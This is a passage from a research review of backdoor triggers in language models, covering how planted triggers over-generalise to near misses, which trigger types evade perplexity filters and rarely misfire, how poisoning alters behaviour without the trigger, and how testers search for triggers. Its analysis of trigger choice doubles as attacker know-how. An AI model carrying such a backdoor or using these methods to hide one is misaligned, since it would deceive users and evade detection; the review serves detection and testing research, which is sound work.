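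A feature that all the training prompts share does not always become a condition. Turner and colleagues trained a model only on bad medical advice, and it still gave misaligned answers on other subjects. An instruction repeated word for word may be easier for a model to pick out than a subject.

Finance is the exception in the results, but the evidence for any difference between subjects is thin. Saxena attributes the exception to the overlap between finance and general knowledge, but with only eight questions, a single one that touched on money could raise the rate to 12.5% if the model always answered it badly. The finance and sport rates are also all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests 80 answers per condition rather than the 400 the paper states. With 80 answers, the gap between 13.75% and 21.25% for Llama could be due to chance, so the misalignment in that model may not be confined at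 all.

The study has other limits. It has one author, covers three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, and uses LoRA adapters for all the fine-tuning. Saxena acknowledges that the effect might depend on LoRA.

### Paraphrases of the instruction

The condition these models learned was not the exact wording. On Qwen, the original instruction about tags produced 21.8% misaligned answers, a close paraphrase 11.2% and a vaguer one 10.0%. Saxena also trained a version in which every prompt asked the model to begin its answer with "it looks like a duck":

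| Requested opening | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| "it looks like a duck" (used in training) | 17.5% |
| "it quacks like a duck" | 23.8% |
| "it walks like a duck" | 17.5% |
| "it's probably a duck" | 15.0% |

The paper takes the higher rate for "quacks" as a sign that the model had generalised to a wider range of duck phrases. But these rates, too, appear to come from 80 answers each, so the difference would be 19 misaligned answers against 14, which chance could easily produce. It is safer to conclude that all four phrases worked about equally well.

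The tests do not establish Saxena's claim that the model responds to the meaning of the instruction. Every variant in the table asks for a particular opening and mentions a duck. A request to begin with "it looks like a goose", or with any set phrase, might have worked just as well, but the paper reports no such test. If such requests did work, the condition would be "the user dictates the opening words", and ordinary users do that quite often. Saxena also argues that responding to meaning sets the model apart from classical backdoors, which a change of one character can disable. Many classical backdoors are less brittle than that, since "tell me earnestly" worked in place of "tell me seriously".

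### Presence, absence and near misses

These results suggest that a distinctive trigger can be enough to separate prompts that contain it from prompts that don't, but that counter-examples are needed to stop the backdoor from firing on near misses. The medical experiments support the first point, though the finance results count somewhat against it. The evidence for the second point is stronger. The emotion classifier behaved normally on clean prompts, but "frankly" alone set off the backdoor nearly every time until counter-examples were added to the training data.

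The second half has exceptions, however. "Instantly" alone had no effect on the emotion classifier even without counter-examples, because the model had happened to learn the other word as the trigger. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiments, similar-looking triggers seldom worked after training on a mixture of poisoned and clean text. An attacker who adds no near misses may still get a narrow backdoor, but cannot control which near misses it excludes.

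Counter-examples don't guarantee a narrow condition either. After training with single-word counter-examples, the emotion classifier's backdoor still fired on two words in the same place, and after training with half triggers, Mistral-7B's still fired on the same string twice. Khilar trained on decoy phrases but still thinks it plausible that fine-tuning on one trigger makes close variants of it effective, so describes the method as finding a "trigger-equivalent token" rather than the trigger itself.

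A direct test would train one model on the same triggered examples in three ways: alone, with clean prompts, and with both clean prompts and near misses. Huang and colleagues included clean data in every version, and Saxena never trained on a near miss with a normal answer, so the evidence on clean prompts and the evidence on near misses still come from different models, behaviours and triggers.

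## How the choice of trigger affects false activations

Counter-examples narrow the condition for a trigger that the attacker has already chosen. The choice itself also affects how often a backdoor fires by accident, because some triggers turn up in ordinary text far more than others, and some have clearer edges. An attacker wants a trigger that meets several demands at once:

- it activates the backdoor reliably;
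- ordinary users rarely set it off by accident;
- it does not look odd to a data filter;
- if the intended victims are ordinary users, it occurs naturally in their prompts.

Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) conclude in *BadNL* that an ideal trigger is easy for a model to learn, overlaps very little with clean data and avoids low-frequency words. The last two requirements conflict, because a word that is not rare will also appear in clean data.

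Making a trigger rare conflicts even more directly with having it occur naturally in prompts. A phrase like "Quartz ledger:" will never affect an ordinary user unless somebody adds it to the prompt.

*The Model Plants the Trigger* looks for a compromise in choosing a backdoor trigger word that will appear in the model's own answers. "Penguin" comes up in too narrow a range of conversations, and "petrichor" (the smell of rain on dry ground) hardly ever comes up without suspicious prompting. The paper chooses "dormant", which fits conversations about volcanoes, bank accounts and biology. This versatility could also cause false activations, because the word may be rare in general chat but fairly common in an assistant for a bank's customers.

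### Rare words and perplexity filters

Many early backdoors used a meaningless string such as "cf" as the trigger. Users seldom type such a string, but it looks out of place in a normal sentence, so a perplexity filter can detect it.

Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. If the model gives the words of an m-word text the probabilities p₁ to pₘ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(−1/m)

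Suppose each word in a ten-word sentence has a probability of 0.1, so that the perplexity is 10. Someone then inserts a strange word with a probability of 0.00001, which also reduces the probability of the next word to 0.001. The perplexity rises to 35. Deleting the strange word brings it back to 10. Deleting an ordinary word instead leaves the strange one in place and makes the word after the gap less likely. If that word's probability falls to 0.01, the perplexity rises to 50.

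The filter that Yang and colleagues tested deletes each word in turn and recalculates the perplexity. It then flags the 10% of words whose deletion leaves the lowest values. They also derived a bound for a simple language model that predicts each word from the one before it. If the word w stands between u and v in a text of m words, then:

perplexity without w ≤ C × [F(w) / P(u, v)]^(1/(m−1)) × (perplexity with w)^(m/(m−1))

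F(w) is the frequency of w in the language model's training text, P(u, v) is the probability of finding u and v side by side in that text, and C is very close to 1. The bound is low when w is rare or when u and v often appear side by side, so even a common word can look suspicious when inserted at a random place.

The table shows the share of poisoned texts in which the filter caught the trigger, and the average length of the test texts before the trigger was added.

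| Dataset | Average length in words | Rare word caught | Whole sentence caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 229 | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| Amazon reviews | 78 | 99.48% | 0.02% |
| Yelp reviews | 135 | 98.28% | 0.01% |
| Twitter (toxicity) | 17 | 69.60% | 0.00% |
| Jigsaw (toxicity) | 64 | 70.36% | 1.16% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the lower rates on the toxicity datasets to the rare swear words already in those texts, which the filter can flag instead of the trigger. Length may also matter, since the filter can flag only one or two words in a typical tweet. But Jigsaw comments are nearly as long as Amazon reviews on average, so length is probably not the main reason.

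The detection figures for whole-sentence triggers exaggerate how well these triggers evade the filter. A trigger sentence counted as caught only if the filter flagged more than half of its words. The Twitter trigger has ten words, so the filter would have to flag at least six. It flags only two or three of the 27 words in a typical tweet with the trigger added, so a detection rate of zero was almost guaranteed.

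SOS, the narrower backdoor trained with negative examples, provides a fairer test because flagging any one of its three trigger words counted as a detection. The attackers placed those words in a natural sentence, and the filter caught at least one of them in only 0.09% to 6.68% of texts. The filter would have caught three randomly chosen words more often, since each has about a 10% chance of being flagged. Natural sentences do seem to hide a trigger from this filter, although the scoring exaggerated the effect.

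The filter also flags a tenth of the words in every clean text, about 23 in a typical IMDB review. A detection rate near 100% therefore means only that the trigger is among the flagged words. It does not show that the filter can tell a poisoned review from a clean one.

A rare string can also occur as a token within more common words. When Yang and colleagues trained a backdoored Jigsaw classifier further on clean tweets, the success rate of the rare-word trigger fell to 34.39%. They suggest that some swear words contain the trigger as a token, so the model learned from the clean tweets to ignore it. If so, people who used those words might have set off the original backdoor by accident. Yang and colleagues report no false triggered rate for rare words, so the size of this effect is unknown.

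### Common grammatical forms

A trigger can be a grammatical form instead of a word. Chen and colleagues rewrote a sentence of each poisoned text in a chosen tense. With the future perfect continuous ("will have been managing"), which people seldom use, the backdoor worked nearly 100% of the time on IMDB. With the present perfect, which occurs in 44% of IMDB reviews, both the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean reviews were about 10% lower.

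We would expect a common trigger to cause both losses. Clean reviews in the present perfect look just like triggered ones but have correct labels, which weakens the backdoor. The backdoor also fires on some of these clean reviews. If it had fired on all of them, accuracy would have fallen by about 22 percentage points, because half of the reviews already have the target label. The loss of about 10 points suggests that it fired on at most about half of the clean present-perfect reviews that did not already have the target label.

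On SST-5, a set of single-sentence film reviews, only 5.3% of the texts contain the present perfect, and using it reduced the success rate by 0.5%. This fits the same explanation, but the two datasets were tested with different types of model. The SST-5 classifier was a large BERT model, and the IMDB classifier was an LSTM, an older type of network. The comparison of two tenses on IMDB is better evidence because both tenses were tested on the same type of model.

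The results for the passive voice are harder to explain. As a trigger, it worked 99.8% of the time on SST-5, where 0.7% of the data contains it, and 94.1% of the time on IMDB, where 3.0% does. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference in frequency. But accuracy on IMDB fell by 4.5%, and false activations on 3.0% of reviews could not cause a loss that large. Either something else damaged the classifier or the count missed many passives. Missed passives seem quite possible in reviews of more than 200 words.

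### Combinations of ordinary words

If a trigger requires several ordinary words together, each can be common while the combination is rare. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* measured false activations on 5,000 general queries for triggers of one to five words, in three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters:

| Words in the trigger | False activations | Number in 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8–1.2% | 40–60 |
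| 2 | 0.2–0.3% | 10–15 |
| 3 | 0.1–0.2% | 5–10 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.1% | 5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the second word. Beyond that, the counts are too small to show much benefit from each extra word.

Two-word triggers misfired about a quarter as often as one-word triggers, which is some evidence that the models learned to require both words. If either word had been enough, two-word triggers should have misfired about twice as often as one-word triggers, provided that the words were equally common.

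But general queries contain few near misses for these triggers, because the trigger words come from particular fields. A query about cooking or grammar will seldom contain even one of them. Perhaps 10% of prompts from people who work in a trigger's field would contain two words of a three-word trigger. If the backdoor fired on 30% of those, it would misfire on 3% of all their prompts. A better test would use queries from the trigger's own field that contain all but one of the trigger words.

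Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, provide indirect evidence about incomplete trigger phrases. They trained versions of a small Gemma model to answer science questions wrongly after "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". They then searched for the triggers automatically, replacing tokens one at a time to make wrong answers more likely. The search recovered the single word in 5.1% of cases and the longer phrases in none. The team attributes this to the search getting no useful signal until the whole phrase is present.

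If that is right, "flower" alone had little effect on the models trained with longer phrases, unlike many fragments of the film-review trigger. But the search usually missed the one-word trigger too, so its failure on longer phrases is only weak evidence that their parts were harmless. Testing each word directly would show whether they were.

### Topics, entities and situations

A perplexity filter cannot detect a topic trigger, because the prompt is an ordinary question. The trigger also occurs naturally. The difficulty for the attacker is that the model may learn a different boundary for the topic than the attacker intended.

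In Yan and colleagues' virtual prompt injection experiments, the slant spread least, relative to its strength on the target, from Joe Biden and most from OpenAI, with abortion in between, although the differences are small enough to be noise. These results only partly support the expectation that a named entity has a clearer boundary than a broad subject, since a prompt usually either mentions the name or doesn't. People discuss OpenAI and its competitors in much the same terms, so a distinct name may not be enough to separate them.

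Some experiments with "topic" triggers use a fixed phrase rather than a topic. One of the comparison attacks in *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) puts the words "Discussing OpenAI" in front of each triggered prompt, whatever the prompt is about. The results therefore don't show whether the model would treat a question about DeepMind as on topic.

A trigger can also be a situation that many different texts could describe. Graham and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer science questions wrongly when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. Their search found no text that resembled the intended logs. They suspect that many different texts would trigger the wrong answers, but that each needs several complementary clues.

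A broad condition may therefore be hard to meet by accident. Once the team gave the search a detector trained on examples of the trigger, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, so the model responded to texts other than its training examples. The team did not measure how often an ordinary log would activate the backdoor.

### Dates and news events

According to *Dating the Model* (2026), many services that provide access to language models add the current date to the prompt without showing the user. The default prompt formats of Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS do so too. When the researchers called Qwen3 through OpenRouter, with no system prompt and no internet access, it could still output the current date.

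That study concerns benchmark scores, but it also matters for backdoors. Suppose the capital-city model agreed with wrong guesses from 2027 onwards. In a service that inserts the date into the prompt, the target set would be every wrong guess made from 2027 onwards. In a service that does not, the model might never show the behaviour. The near misses would be prompts written before 2027 that mention that year, such as a question about a conference planned for 2027.

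A condition based on events has no such exact boundary. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B to produce a fixed hostile phrase when a prompt referred to events after a certain time. Graham and colleagues describe the trigger as news headlines from 2023, which stand in for events after a model's release. The model has to infer from names and subjects whether a headline is recent enough, and a headline about a football final or a flood may give no clue to its year.

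Graham and colleagues ran their search on this model and found that a single token was sometimes enough to activate the backdoor. The search produced headlines about the war in Ukraine, the company Meta and chips for AI. Some mentioned the Covid variant Omicron, which does not appear in the backdoor's training set, so the model had learned something more general than a list of headlines.

The model may also have learned a condition that starts too early. Facebook took the name Meta in October 2021, the World Health Organization named Omicron the following month, and Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so a headline on any of these subjects could easily come from 2022. If such headlines activate the backdoor, the condition is closer to "recent news" than to "news from 2023", and a user who asks about the first winter of Omicron could trigger it.

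The search results can't show how often this would happen, because the search built texts specifically to bring out the hostile phrase, and those texts averaged only 1.1 out of 10 for resemblance to a plausible headline from the intended period. Measuring over-triggering would require the activation rate on real headlines from each month on both sides of the cutoff.

Price and colleagues also released a model that allows a rough comparison with a fixed string. It too starts from Llama-2-7B and produces the same phrase, but its trigger is the DEPLOYMENT string that Bullwinkel and colleagues also used. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that related prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" did not activate it. The paper also reports that requests to play an archaic character did not activate a model whose trigger is a pair of lines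 from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the prompt.

However, these near misses resemble the triggers mainly in meaning, whereas the fragments that often activated the backdoor for Bullwinkel and colleagues were pieces of the trigger string itself. A tester should therefore try pieces and misspellings if the trigger is a fixed string, and related subjects and earlier news if it is an event.

The model learns all of these conditions, so they can have fuzzy edges. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack whose condition has no fuzzy edges, because software around the model checks whether the prompt contains a literal string.

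### The types compared

No study has tested all these triggers on one model, so the table combines results from very different experiments. The filter entries for grammatical forms, topics and events are inferences from how a perplexity filter works.

| Trigger | Activates reliably | Rarely fires by accident | Passes a perplexity filter | Occurs naturally in victims' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
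| Rare word | yes | probably, unless it is part of other words | rarely in reviews, about 30% of the time in toxicity data | no |
| Whole sentence | yes | no, since fragments often work | yes | seldom in full, though fragments do |
| Common grammatical form | less well the more common it is | no | probably | yes |
| Combination of ordinary words | yes, given enough training examples | yes on general queries, but near misses need counter-examples | usually, within a natural sentence | yes, among people who use those words |
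| Topic or entity | often only partly | depends on how clear the boundary is | yes, since nothing is inserted | yes |
| News event | yes, but the rate is unclear | uncertain, especially for slightly earlier news | yes, since nothing is inserted | yes, once the event has happened |

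## How poisoning changes a model even when the trigger is absent

Poisoning can cause false activations even without a loose trigger, by making the behaviour itself easier to bring about, so that prompts that don't resemble the trigger also produce it. This could affect anyone with an unusual prompt, whereas a loose trigger affects people whose prompts happen to resemble it.

### Two effects and a threshold

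Suppose each prompt gives the model some push towards the poisoned behaviour, and the behaviour has a bar that the push must clear:

score = push − bar

The logistic formula used for trigger words turns this score into a probability. Poisoning can increase the trigger's contribution to the score, which strengthens the link between trigger and behaviour. It can also lower the bar, which is the formula's bias with its sign reversed. Lowering the bar raises the score of every prompt, including those without the trigger.

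Suppose the capital-city model starts with a bar of 10. A plain question gives no push, and any odd opening gives a push of 6, because unfamiliar text makes the answers less reliable. The table shows three ways training could reach 98% on the trigger. Each cell gives the push and the probability that the model agrees with a wrong guess.

| Opening of the question | Precise trigger, bar 10 | Loose trigger, bar 10 | Lowered bar, bar 4 |
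|---|---|---|---|
| "Quartz ledger:" | 14 (98%) | 14 (98%) | 8 (98%) |
| "Quartz tally:" | 6 (2%) | 12 (88%) | 6 (88%) |
| "Velvet canoe:" | 6 (2%) | 6 (2%) | 6 (88%) |
| none | 0 (under 0.01%) | 0 (under 0.01%) | 0 (2%) |

Testing "Velvet canoe:", which has nothing in common with the trigger, can show whether the model is responding to phrases that resemble the trigger or has become more prone to the poisoned behaviour in general. Testing a near match to the trigger can't separate these explanations, because both give 88%.

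The last row shows how a model can have no leakage on plain prompts even though many unrelated strings set off the behaviour. Plain prompts don't push the model towards the behaviour, so the threshold for setting it off can fall a long way before they reach it. Clean training examples don't prevent this, because the training loss is already close to zero when the behaviour has a probability of 2%. The test would probably miss it too, since on 96 plain questions, the number Khilar used, a 2% rate adds only about two wrong answers to the eleven or twelve the model already gets wrong.

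*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor that also fired on variations of its trigger, apparently without becoming easier to set off in general. The trigger was a citation of a particular RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. Citations of other RFCs also worked, in various wordings, but a citation of an ISO standard in the same form did not. Poisoning can also make a behaviour so easy to set off that it appears on ordinary prompts. According to *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), the original training data for one planted refusal in the BackdoorLLM benchmark often made models refuse without the trigger.

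A lower threshold for the planted behaviour can also show up in a model's word probabilities before it affects the answers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compared backdoored models with their base models on ordinary text and listed the words whose probability had risen most. Words from the planted behaviour ranked high, even though the text contained no trigger. When training penalised the models for departing from the base model on clean inputs, those words fell far down the list. Poisoning therefore often leaves this trace, but a backdoor can work without it.

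### Six models and many unrelated tokens

Hughes, Xing and colleagues measured changes that appear without the trigger in the models they built for *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models. They fine-tuned six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each training set combined triggered prompts, the same prompts without the trigger, paired with normal responses, and ordinary instructions.

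The table gives the percentage of test prompts that produced the poisoned behaviour, first without the trigger and then with it, for the strongest backdoor of each kind.

| Poisoned behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| answering requests it should refuse | 11, 38 | 13, 22 | 1, 64 | 23, 82 | 45, 79 | 0, 40 |
| labelling unsafe messages "safe" | 13, 100 | 1, 100 | 14, 100 | 1, 15 | 0, 70 | 8, 96 |
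| strongly negative tone | 2, 83 | 1, 85 | 2, 5 | 1, 71 | 3, 75 | 1, 8 |
| negativity about one person | 0, 95 | 0, 63 | 3, 92 | 0, 97 | 0, 55 | 0, 100 |

Without the trigger, the poisoned behaviour appears at most 3% of the time in 17 of the 24 cells. In three of those 17, the backdoor hardly worked even with the trigger, so there was little behaviour that could appear without it. The clearest exceptions are the 8B and 12B models trained to answer requests they should refuse.

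The team also added each of about 24,000 random tokens to the test prompts, in the position the trigger had held during training. On the 8B model with the refusal backdoor, the median token produced the behaviour 53% of the time. On the 4B model trained to mislabel messages, 97% of random tokens flipped the label.

The threshold picture suggests different explanations for these two results. The 8B model already showed the behaviour on 23% of prompts without the trigger. Raising that to 53% takes a push of only about 1.3 in log-odds, which fits a low threshold that many strings can cross. The 4B model's rate without the trigger was 1%, so a token needs a push of about 4.6 to make the wrong label more likely than not. Almost every token in the sample would have to push that hard in the same direction, which seems unlikely if the push came from the tokens' meanings.

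What the tokens do have in common is that each is an extra token where the trigger used to be. The clean training prompts had nothing added there, so the model could have learned the condition "something has been added here". That is an extremely loose trigger, and it would produce the same result as a lowered bar. (The 1% and the 97% may also come from different versions of the model, since the table shows only the strongest backdoor.)

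Activation by unrelated strings is therefore strong evidence against a precise trigger, but weaker evidence that poisoning made the behaviour easier to elicit in general. A better test of general susceptibility would add no string. In the capital-city model, for example, the user could repeat the wrong guess or sound more certain of it. Hughes and colleagues say that their backdoored models were significantly easier to push into misbehaviour by ordinary means, which would support general susceptibility, but the figures in their post are for added strings.

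The same ambiguity affects a result in *ToxScreen*, which trained an 8B model to respond to various phrases for Joe Biden. Phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama then triggered the poisoned behaviour up to 97% of the time, and the paper concludes that the trigger had widened to prominent American politicians. That may well be right, but a backdoored version of the same 8B model responded to the median random token 53% of the time, so a greater tendency to produce the behaviour on any prompt could account for part of the effect. Testing names of people outside politics would help to settle this.

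Hughes and colleagues also trained a model to label code "safe" when a trigger word was present. The word then had the same effect on material that wasn't code, though the behaviour still depended on the trigger. They don't report how often this happened.

### Behaviours that are harder to isolate

*ToxScreen* also tried to prevent changes when the trigger is absent. It trained four of the models on triggered examples while penalising any departure from the original model's outputs and internal activity on clean ones. The negative tone still appeared on about 68% of prompts with the trigger and 3% without it. These figures exclude the 8B model, whose general abilities collapsed.

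With the penalty, the refusal backdoor mostly failed, succeeding about 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% in matching runs without it. Excluding the collapsed 8B runs would raise the 9% only to about 12%. The team suggest that the penalty conflicts with the internal change needed to stop a model refusing. Safety training sets a high threshold for answering such requests, and the models may have learned the backdoor largely by lowering it. The penalty might also have been too strong for this behaviour, since the team did not find settings that worked for every model.

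Poisoning also changed scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, even though none of the questions contains the trigger. Hughes and colleagues found that poisoned models scored from about 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher than models fine-tuned on clean data. Scores on three other benchmarks, which test reasoning and common sense, mostly changed little. A ten-point change on one benchmark moves the average over all four by only 2.5 points, so it is hard to see in the average.

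Refusal backdoors lowered the TruthfulQA score, while negativity backdoors raised it. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean that those models became more truthful. The planted negativity may have made them reject more popular beliefs even without the trigger, and the popular beliefs in this benchmark are often wrong. The study did not test this explanation.

Other backdoors seem to leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) replaced the trigger with a neutral identifier, in a test much like the "Velvet canoe:" one, and the planted output appeared in at most 0.06% of samples after post-training. *Winter Soldier* (2025) includes a similar check with random characters and random tokens, and only the secret prompt produced the secret response. However, that check consists of example outputs, so it can't establish that the rate is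 low.

A particular secret response may be easier to isolate because an ordinary model has almost no tendency to produce it. By contrast, many ordinary prompts already make a chat model more likely to agree, refuse or complain.

A deliberate search can find a string that produces a given output even when random strings don't, because it can keep changing the string to make that output more likely. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which contestants looked for strings that would make a backdoored model produce given outputs. The winners nearly always succeeded, with strings that resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. This doesn't show that poisoning made the outputs easier to produce, since a search might succeed on a clean model too. One team proposed measuring how long a search takes from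 a random starting point. Comparing that time with the time for an unpoisoned model would give a rough measure of how much easier poisoning had made it to produce the outputs.

### Semantic drift in image models

Poisoning can also damage a model's responses to trigger-free prompts without making the planted behaviour more common. Chen and Zhu (2026) studied this in text-to-image models in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*. In these models, a text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, which an image generator uses to produce the picture. In their main example, the attacker retrains the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4 so that a trigger produces a black-and-white picture. When they asked for a black-and-white photo of a cat, without the trigger, the poisoned model produced a colour one.

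Their measure, SEMAD (Semantic Alignment and Drift), has two parts. The first compares the embeddings of the same prompt x in the clean and the backdoored encoder:

SDS(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_bd(x))

This drift score is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge. The second part compares the pictures, which the two models generate from the same random seed:

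Δs(x) = s(x, I_bd) − s(x, I_clean)

Here, s is the score that CLIP, a separate, unmodified model, gives a picture for how well it matches the prompt. A negative Δs means the backdoored model's picture matches less well.

Chen and Zhu used 120 trigger-free prompts that asked for the attacked style in various words, such as "grayscale", and 120 that asked for an ordinary photo or image of the same subjects. The average drift was 9.43 times as large for the first group as for the second when the planted style was black and white, 3.17 times as large when it was blur, and 1.50 times as large when the planted content was a dog. In the black-and-white attack, pictures for the first group also matched their prompts significantly less well (p < 0.001).

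For the dog, matching did not differ significantly (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu's figures don't support their claim that the worst-affected prompts still suffered severe failures. The Δs cut-off for the worst 5% of prompts was −0.026 for dog-related prompts and −0.023 for unrelated ones, and among the worst 1% the unrelated prompts did slightly worse.

In the black-and-white result, poisoning made the planted style harder to get by asking for it, which is almost the opposite of making the style easier to elicit. The drift score could not have shown this, because it measures how far an embedding moved but not whether it moved towards the planted style. Poisoning can also make the planted output appear more readily. In *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026), an attack on image generators sometimes produced the planted image when the prompt asked for the attack's target class. Unrelated classes stayed clean,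 and duplicating the training examples of the affected class removed the fault in at least one setting.

How much of the model the attacker retrains also matters. Chen and Zhu tested an attack that left the encoder frozen and trained only the embedding of one new token, and they found little loss of matching on trigger-free prompts. SOS, the narrower film-review backdoor, also changed only embeddings, those of its three trigger words.

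None of these experiments used a language model that writes text. Chen and Zhu found a similar pattern in an image classifier, so the drift isn't limited to image generation, but all their attacks target models that work with images. A language model also has no separate encoder whose output must stay compatible with a fixed image generator, so the sizes of the effects probably don't carry over. A tester should still look for damage near the planted behaviour as well as near the trigger, because both the drift and the TruthfulQA changes could disappear in an average over unrelated tasks. For the capital-city model, that would mean using prompts in which the user offers an opinion while asking about another subject.

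### What a clean control rules out

Some apparent leakage is a model's ordinary behaviour. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that one poisoned model produced the target behaviour on 18% of clean prompts, and attributes this to the model's own tendency to comply with them.

The clean control in *ToxScreen* trains on the same data as the poisoned model, except for the poisoned examples, so fine-tuning on the clean data alone can't explain the TruthfulQA changes. But this control doesn't show which part of the poisoned examples caused them. Training on hundreds of negative answers might change a model's score even without a trigger. The comparison can also exaggerate a change, because the control for a refusal backdoor trains on many refusals with nothing to balance them, which might shift the control's own score.

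As a control, Chen and Zhu fine-tuned a clean encoder on general captions, and it changed little on general prompts. This shows that fine-tuning need not disturb ordinary prompts, but not how harmless training on black-and-white pictures would affect prompts for black-and-white pictures, which is where they found the damage.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compares a backdoored model with a control trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Some apparent signs of a backdoor were just as strong in the control, so they came from training on the trigger, not from a link between the trigger and the planted behaviour.

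None of these controls would show whether poisoning had lowered the 4B model's threshold for the poisoned behaviour in *ToxScreen* or taught it to respond to any added token. To find out, a researcher could train a second poisoned model with extra clean examples that pair random tokens, in the trigger's place, with normal answers. If new random tokens then no longer set off the behaviour, the first model had probably learned to respond to any added token. If the behaviour was still unusually easy to bring out without adding anything, the threshold had also fallen.

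## What over-triggering gives away to a tester

A tester who suspects a backdoor can detect it with any prompt that sets off the behaviour, even without guessing the trigger. Over-triggering increases the number of such prompts, so it makes the backdoor easier to detect, although it can make the trigger harder to identify.

### How many prompts a search takes

The upper bound that follows from a result of zero can also be used the other way round. If a share f of prompts sets off the behaviour, the number of independent prompts that gives a 95% chance of at least one activation is:

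n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 / f

Suppose an attacker wants the capital-city model to agree with wrong guesses about Peru only, and such guesses make up 1 in 100,000 ordinary prompts. If the model has learned to agree only with wrong guesses about Peru, a tester needs about 300,000 random prompts to be likely to see the behaviour. If it agrees with wrong guesses about any country, and those make up 1 in 1,000 prompts, about 3,000 are enough.

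A tester who suspects geography can sample only geography questions. Suppose these make up 1 in 500 of all prompts and include all the activating ones. The activation rate in the sample is then 500 times as high:

| Condition the model learned | Random prompts needed | Geography questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| wrong guesses about Peru | 300,000 | 600 |
| wrong guesses about any country | 3,000 | 5 |

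The tester needs fewer prompts only because they already suspect a topic. Without that suspicion, they could look for the narrower backdoor by testing 500 topics of equal size, but at 600 prompts per topic this would again take 300,000 prompts. A shortlist of 20 topics would take only 12,000, but if it left out geography, the tester would not find the backdoor however many prompts they used.

Trigger phrases need a different search, because ordinary prompts rarely contain them. Trying every phrase as long as "Quartz ledger:" would take far too many prompts. But if "ledger" alone triggered the behaviour, a tester could find it in at most 49,152 prompts, by putting each token in the vocabulary in front of a question with a wrong guess.

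These figures cover only producing the behaviour, and the tester still has to notice it. At the average spillover rate in *PoisonForge*, about 640 prompts from non-target tasks give a 95% chance that the planted entity appears at least once. If that entity is Guatemala, a tester who isn't already looking for it will not notice one mention in 640 answers.

### Comparing several models on suspected topics

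A slanted opinion is especially hard to notice because there is often no correct answer to compare it with. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda via AI?*, use other models' answers for comparison instead. Their method, RAVEN, needs only the ability to send prompts to the models, and it has four steps:

1. The tester chooses sensitive topics and several perspectives on each. The study used 12 topics with three perspectives each, and ten prompts for every pair, which makes 360 prompts.
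2. Several models answer each prompt repeatedly. In the study, five models gave six answers each.
3. A language model groups answers that mean the same thing. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).
4. Where a model's entropy is 0.3 or less, the tester checks how many of the other models disagree with its usual answer.

The entropy is 0 when all six answers agree and 0.45 when one differs, so the threshold of 0.3 accepts only unanimous answers. A suspicion score then gives equal weight to the model's confidence, which is highest at zero entropy, and to the share of other models that disagree. (The published scores don't follow this formula exactly. A unanimous model with 75% of the others against it should score 87.5 out of 100, but such cases have scores from 85 to 92.5.)

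To test RAVEN, Min and colleagues planted a negative slant against a public figure in four models. RAVEN flagged all four, with average scores between 86.5 and 91.7.

However, models with no known backdoor scored just as high. RAVEN flagged unusual answers on nine of the 12 topics, and GPT-4o scored 100 for firmly rejecting a middle-ground climate policy. Min and colleagues count these cases as backdoors too, since their definition includes accidental slants from the training data. But any firm opinion that other models don't share would get a high score. The original Llama-3.1 scored 85 on a question about what appears to be the same public figure, while the version with the planted slant averaged 87.5. RAVEN can therefore direct a tester to unusual answers, but the score doesn't show whether anyone planted them.

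The tester also has to choose the topics in advance, which Min and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, and their test topics seem to have included the public figure they attacked. A slant that spreads to neighbouring subjects gives the tester, in principle, more chances to choose an affected topic, but RAVEN would probably miss a faint spread because it requires unanimous answers. After Yan and colleagues' attack on OpenAI, 11.5% of answers about DeepMind were negative. If answers were independent, all six answers to a prompt would be negative about once in 430,000 prompts. Even for OpenAI itself, where 72% of answers were negative, all six would be negative for only 14% of prompts. Repeated answers to one prompt tend to be alike, so the true chances are higher, but RAVEN is still better suited to detecting a strong slant than a weak one.

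### Searching for the trigger of a known behaviour

Hughes and colleagues tried to recover the actual trigger phrases. They assumed the tester has the model's weights but not its training data, and knows what behaviour to look for.

Two of their methods build a string step by step, using the model's gradients to choose changes that make the behaviour more likely. The first, GCG, searches for any string that stops the model from refusing. The second also rewards strings that rotate the internal direction associated with refusal. Both found strings that worked, but neither recovered the planted trigger.

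Hughes and colleagues found it easy to tell that something was odd about the poisoned models, but hard to recover the triggers consistently. Over-triggering is a likely reason for the difficulty. Many unrelated tokens also set off the behaviour in these models, and in Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked only about halfway down the list of tokens tested. A search that accepts any string that works is therefore unlikely to end at the one the attacker chose.

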